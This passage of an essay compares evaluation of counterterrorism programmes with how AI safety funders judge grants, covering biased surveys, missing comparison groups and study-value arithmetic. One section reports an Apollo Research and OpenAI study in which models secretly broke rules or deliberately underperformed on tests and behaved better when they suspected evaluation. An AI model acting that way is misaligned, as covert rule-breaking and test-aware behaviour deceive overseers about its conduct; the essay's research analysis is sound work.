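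Researchers could get results sooner by counting all violent offences instead of only extremist ones. Radical behaviour correlates with a criminal record and earlier imprisonment, which gives some reason to think that extremist and ordinary violence have common causes. Ordinary violence would still be an intermediate outcome, though much closer to an attack than feeling welcome at a volunteer event.

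Criminal records have their own bias. Police may watch a programme's participants more closely than other people and so catch more of their offences, which would make the programme look harmful. If police also use a risk scale to decide whom to watch, people with high scores will be arrested more often even if they commit no more offences, and the scale will appear to predict crime.

A recent study improves on the older evidence about risk factors but does not test the link with violence. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) took the 12 factors that had the highest correlations with radical intentions in the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues. They measured them in 10,407 people from 40 countries to see which were still associated with radical intentions after allowing for the others. Three consistently were: moral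 neutralisation (finding justifications for violence), obsessive passion (a rigid commitment that controls the person) and perceived discrimination.

The result on discrimination is especially useful because the earlier evidence was weak. Wolfowicz and colleagues had estimated the correlation between discrimination and intentions at 0.37, but from only 115 people and with an interval from −0.09 to 0.70. The finding on moral neutralisation is less surprising, since people who say they would use violence for a cause tend to say that such violence is justified.

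The outcome was still what people said they would do. In most countries, Bélanger and colleagues also recruited supporters of the main governing party, who presumably have less reason than its opponents to turn to political violence. In Spain, they surveyed 80 imprisoned jihadists. Moral neutralisation and obsessive passion were still related to violent intentions in this group, but the result for discrimination was weaker and less certain. They compared these answers with the prisoners' current intentions, not with what the prisoners had done or later did. If researchers could link the answers to later convictions, they could begin to test whether the scales predict violence, although at a reoffending rate of 5% only about four of the 80 would offend again.

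## What the counterterrorism record suggests for AI risk funding

Funders of work on AI risk try to lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, such as people losing control of a very capable system or using one to build a biological weapon. Like evaluators of P/CVE programmes, they can't count the event they want to prevent, so they have to judge their grants by something else. This comparison with counterterrorism is an inference from what the funders publish about their methods, not one they make themselves. It fits some kinds of grant much better than others.

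AI safety funding is growing quickly. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. The listed funders' totals are roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders also give through one another.

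### How funders choose grants

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, seems to judge applications mainly on the plan and the people. In a call for tools that help people forecast and reason, it promised to look primarily at how likely a project was to succeed and how much success would affect high-stakes decisions. It also has a call on AI governance, which covers laws, standards and company policies. In a question under a different call, by Mousa, a programme officer, a reader lists three criteria for the first stage of the governance call: theory of change (the steps by which a project should reduce risk), track record and strategic judgement. Coefficient Giving adds that applicants who know its general outlook on AI will probably do better, but that many strong applicants will disagree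 with its staff.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in 2026. Most of the managers had other jobs in the field. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the outgoing lead calls the fund's track record "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement".

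Before a project starts, a funder can judge little besides the plan and the people. These judgements are forecasts. Like GAO's 2004 review of counterterrorism strategies, they don't assess results, so someone has to check those later. Agreement among experts doesn't provide that check. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a survey that asked people how valuable various grants would be. One commenter found coherent patterns in the answers but pointed out that this doesn't show the answers were correct.

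### What funders publish about results

Coefficient Giving also funds global health, where its claims are much more specific. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits its grants to evidence-backed health programmes with saving over 100,000 lives. For AI, the letter says that the organisation "jumpstarted" a field and supported people who went on to do field-defining work. Since the same organisation made both claims, the AI claim is probably less specific because researchers cannot count AI catastrophes as they count deaths in a health trial, not because the organisation lacks interest in measurement.

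His main AI example is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. It began as a student side project with five fellows, got its first $250,000 from the funder in 2019, and now takes around 100 people per cohort. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

That 80% has no comparison group. MATS admits between 4% and 7% of applicants, and those it admits are able and already interested in the field, so many would have found a job in it anyway. If 70% would have, MATS increased the share who found one by 10 percentage points, whereas if only 20% would have, the increase was 60 points.

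The most detailed evidence on what draws people into the field comes from a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that 60% of 329 respondents named a programme or organisation her team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. They listed the influences without prompting. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by the careers service 80,000 Hours, with 20%.

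The survey covered people who were already working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it would have missed a student who attended the same university group but became a banker. British inquiries after terrorist attacks have the opposite gap, because they leave out the people whom Prevent turned away from violence. Neither method can give a success rate. Bergal also warns that her team found respondents partly through organisations that run such programmes, and that a survey from their funder may have prompted people to think of projects the funder had paid for.

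Even an accurate answer to "what influenced you?" doesn't show how large the effect was. Bergal's basic argument for this kind of work is that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field for life nearly doubles their own impact. That is right if the friend would otherwise never have joined, but if he would have joined six months later, the gain is only a fortieth of a 20-year career.

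In the personal accounts Bergal collected, some influences seem to have been decisive, while others seem mainly to have sped things up. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and is certain it would not exist without MATS. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, guesses that having friends at Oxford who thought about AI safety made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner, though this also led her to a fellowship. Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have found his way into AI governance regardless, only more slowly. Bergal says she partly cherry-picked these accounts, so they can't show which case is typical.

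Manifund, a platform that lets selected people make grants from its budget, relies on successes more directly. Its *Regranting in 2026* argues that because a few big successes matter most, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". The first example is a $143,000 grant in 2023 that helped start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and obtained $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

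This argument has some merit, because if one grant does more good than all the others cost, a funder needn't show that the average grant works. But she must still show that the successful project would not have found money elsewhere and that no other grant did comparable harm. The success in this example is itself a second funder's decision, so if both funders were wrong about what reduces risk, the $160 million would only make the mistake bigger.

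Outside assessment is scarce too. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes an attempt to assess organisations that recommend or make grants on catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can approached eight of them in 2026, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. It plans to assess the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in early 2027. By then the new fund will have made grants, but it will be less than a year old, so few of them can have had much effect.

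Giving What We Can had already assessed the LTFF, but doesn't think the result applies to a new fund with a different team and scope. That is reasonable, but it shows a weakness of assessing grantmakers instead of grants, because findings about particular people's judgement lose most of their use when those people leave. If someone had found out whether a £30,000 grant to a beginner changes what he does three years later, the new team could use the answer.

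### Rare catastrophes and rare successes

The rarity of events makes evaluation even harder for AI risk than for counterterrorism, because there has never been an AI catastrophe. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year (an invented figure) and a programme might halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% if the programme does nothing and 95% if it works. After ten such years, someone who started out 50% confident that the programme works should be about 51% confident.

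Countries with few terrorist attacks can use evidence from countries with many, or pool their data. A global catastrophe would leave no unaffected country for comparison, and perhaps no survivors to make the comparison. The risk also changes as AI systems become more capable every few months. An interrupted time series works only if the earlier pattern would have continued without the intervention, and there is little reason to expect the pattern of 2024 to continue in 2027.

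A funder could count the smaller failures of AI systems that do happen. These would be an intermediate outcome, like attitudes in P/CVE, and useful only to the extent that the measures that prevent small failures also prevent large ones.

Rare successes are hard to evaluate for the same reason as rare attacks, at least for funders who depend on a few of them. EA Funds, which houses the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to yield little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. Suppose one method of choosing grants produces a home run in every 50 grants and a second method produces one in every 100. As with a measure that halves attacks, a funder would need about 46 home runs from the first method and 23 from the second to tell them apart, or roughly 2,300 grants by each method. The LTFF made a little over 820 grants in nine years.

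So a fund of that size can't learn which of its methods is better from rare, very large successes alone. It can learn from more common outcomes, such as whether a grantee finished the project or found a job in the field, if it assumes that these are related to the large successes.

### What funders and laboratories keep to themselves

Funders know more about their grants than they publish. In a job advertisement quoted in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving says it has learned from over a decade of watching what its grants did or didn't achieve, and from private information about grantees. These lessons may well improve its decisions, but outsiders can't check them.

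Some of the secrecy is justified. EA Funds plans to omit sensitive grants from its public database but include them in the totals of its quarterly reports, which will also assess impact. The same compromise would suit counterterrorism, because publishing totals rarely puts anyone at risk.

The data inside AI laboratories are harder to get. A laboratory knows how often its safeguards failed in testing and what changed between two versions of a model, but publishing a description of how someone got past a safeguard could help others do the same. Laboratories also have trade secrets to protect and presumably want to avoid embarrassment.

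A ministry can order its own agency to open its files, but a foundation can only ask a private company to do so, or pay for research that doesn't need the company's help. For some questions, the evaluator might need only the date on which a safeguard changed and the number of failures before and after. As with the embassy walls, a company could release these figures without revealing how the safeguard works.

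### Comparisons that funders could set up themselves

Commissioning an outcome evaluation is almost entirely the funder's decision. A foundation doesn't depend on annual votes in a parliament, and it can choose before a grant begins what to record. The useful steps are the same as for a mentoring programme, and include keeping a list of the people who were not selected.

Funders of AI work reject most applicants, so they already have a list of people who sought funding and didn't get it. The Long-Term Future Fund's scores would allow a fairly strong quasi-experiment, because applications just above the funding threshold were probably much like those just below it. If the applicants just above the threshold were much more likely to be working on AI risk three years later, the grant would be a good explanation. The comparison would fail if many of those just below it got similar grants from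 another fund, which has become more likely as the number of funders has grown.

Training programmes could go further and use a lottery. MATS could admit its best applicants as usual and draw lots for the last places among those who are hard to rank. It would need about 80 lottery winners and 80 losers to distinguish an 80% chance of working in the field from a 60% chance, with the usual 80% statistical power. A few cohorts could supply that many. Some rejected applicants enter the field by other routes. Ryan Kidd, who now leads MATS, once applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations.

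A lottery would show whether training gets people into the field, but funders would still have to assume that more people in the field means less risk.

AI risk funders have plenty of money but few grants staff, which is a reason to pay outsiders to evaluate outcomes. An independent evaluator takes up a few hours of a grantmaker's time and has less of a stake in the answer. Even so, staff time is limited, and Coefficient Giving has changed how it approves some technical grants in order to move faster. A stronger objection to evaluation is that an answer in three years may come too late, which would make a study less valuable.

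### Experiments on copies of a model

Technical research on AI has an advantage over counterterrorism research because it can observe something very close to the counterfactual. Nobody can rerun 1973 without metal detectors to see what would have happened, but a researcher can keep a copy of an AI model from before a safety measure was applied, give both versions the same tasks and compare what they do.

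Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 simulated situations that differed from those in training, looking for "covert actions" such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after it.

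If runs are independent, a laboratory can detect a halving of a 13% rate with about 320 runs of each version. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, it would need 457,000 runs of each version, as many as the people a P/CVE trial would need in each group. This is still feasible, because at a hypothetical ten cents a run it would cost about $46,000 per version. In practice the laboratory would need more runs, because a model tends to respond similarly to similar situations, so its runs cluster, as attacks do.

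The main weakness is that a model may recognise a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions at higher levels of it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement.

Suppose a model breaks a rule 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. Before training it recognises half of all tests, so researchers measure a 5% rate of rule-breaking. If training only teaches it to recognise 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The experiment would show a tenfold improvement even though the model would behave exactly as before with ordinary users. A man in a mentoring programme can likewise tell his mentor what the mentor wants to hear, but an evaluator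 can later check police records for his name. The closest equivalent for a model is to monitor what it does in real use, and the laboratory owns most of that data.

Results also go out of date, because a measure that worked on o3 may fail on its successor. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a call for research, describes the science of testing what models can do as underdeveloped. Researchers don't yet understand well how improvements made after a model's initial training change its abilities.

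Experiments of this kind suit only some of the work that funders pay for. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Many such projects could include a test on copies. Coefficient Giving made $157 million in technical safety grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is about two fifths of the $400 million in the funders' digest. Bergal's team, which funds training, university groups and events, gave away over $150 million.

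Advocacy is the hardest work to evaluate because there is only one US Congress, and many groups lobby it on the same bill. A funder could count meetings with officials, but a grantee who knows this can hold more meetings. The best available evidence is probably the kind used in theory-based evaluation, such as a clause in a law that matches a grantee's draft and nobody else's. Such a match would support the claim that the grantee changed the law, but not that the law reduced the risk.

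### How much a study is worth

Suppose a funder can put her budget into one of two programmes. One would achieve 2 units of risk reduction and the other 1, and nobody knows which is which. If she picks blindly, she can expect 1.5 units. A study that identifies the better programme with probability $q$ raises this to $2q + (1-q) = 1+q$. If the study costs a share $c$ of the budget and results scale with spending, she breaks even when $(1-c)(1+q) = 1.5$, so

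$$c = 1-\frac{1.5}{1+q}$$

A study that is right 80% of the time gives the funder 1.8 units before its cost, so she could spend up to 17% of the budget on it before she would do worse than guessing. For a study that is right 55% of the time, the limit is 3%. Applied to the $157 million for technical safety, those limits would be about $26 million and $5 million.

The assumption that results scale with spending matters a great deal, and so do the others.

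| Assumption | Most a study is worth if right 80% of the time | If right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The programmes achieve 2 units and 1 unit | 17% | 3% |
| They achieve 10 units and 1 unit | 33% | 8% |
| One achieves 2 units and the other does 1 unit of harm | 64% | 23% |
| 2 units and 1 unit, but results grow with the square root of spending | 4% | 0.1% |
| 2 units and 1 unit, but the study takes the first two years of a five-year budget | 11% | 2% |

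In the fourth row, four times the money only doubles the result, so the funder does best to split her money between the two programmes. If she already does, she gains little by learning which is better. Coefficient Giving says that it spreads its bets on AI and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. If the returns on each bet fall quickly as spending rises, Coefficient Giving needs evaluation less than a funder who backs one approach.

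The possibility of harm is a strong argument for the opposite conclusion. Bergal believes that work to attract people to the field has been good on balance, but she acknowledges that it can misrepresent ideas, put off people who might have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who do damage. She cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, as an example of someone in this community who did harm.

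The last row shows how urgency reduces the value of a slow study. If only three years matter instead of five, a two-year study that is right 80% of the time is worth 6%, and if only two years matter, it is worth nothing. EA Funds cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will do most to determine whether the field grows large enough in time. Someone who accepts this should prefer quick tests on models and study past grants for everything else. The outcomes of grants from 2021 already exist, so studying them could take months rather than years.

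A study is also worthless if no result would change the decision. A funder who is already 85% sure that the first programme is better should stay with it even if an 80% accurate study favours the other, because her confidence would fall only to about 59%. She should either look for a more accurate study or save the money. She might also ask what her 85% is based on, since most of the field's evidence on outcomes has no comparison group.

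### Whether to wait for evidence

Governments face a harder version of this choice, because a law on AI binds everyone. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues, 2025) argues that scientific understanding and systematic analysis should guide such laws. It also calls for policies that produce evidence faster, such as encouraging companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

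In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, especially those that are hard to measure or have no precedent. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They think regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would do so.

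The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, since both want governments to make companies' practices easier to study. They differ mainly in emphasis: Bommasani and colleagues warn against policy that follows hype instead of science, and Casper and colleagues warn against inaction while the evidence comes in. The history of tobacco is a good reason to distrust a company that asks for delay, but it doesn't show that the evidence for a particular AI rule is good enough.

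The counterterrorism record offers some support to each side, although neither paper relies on it. RAND's researchers suspected that evaluations had increased mainly for programmes that are easy to evaluate, which is the bias Casper and colleagues expect. If the United States had waited in 1973 for a rigorous study of metal detectors, it would probably have had dozens more hijackings. But a rule of acting before there is proof would also have supported the raid on Libya, which went ahead without rigorous evidence and whose immediate result seems to have been more attacks.

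A government can avoid part of this dilemma by requiring companies to report failures for a year before a safety rule takes effect. This gives evaluators a baseline and delays the rule by a year at most. If the rule can't wait, the government can start the reporting and the rule together, and compare companies that must comply at once with smaller ones that get more time. This design is weak because the companies would differ in other ways, but introducing the rule everywhere without any records would leave even less evidence.

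Foundations can reasonably act on weaker evidence than governments, because a grant that achieves nothing usually wastes only the donor's money. Grants for advocacy are an exception, because a law that a funded group helped to pass may stay in force for decades after the grant ends.
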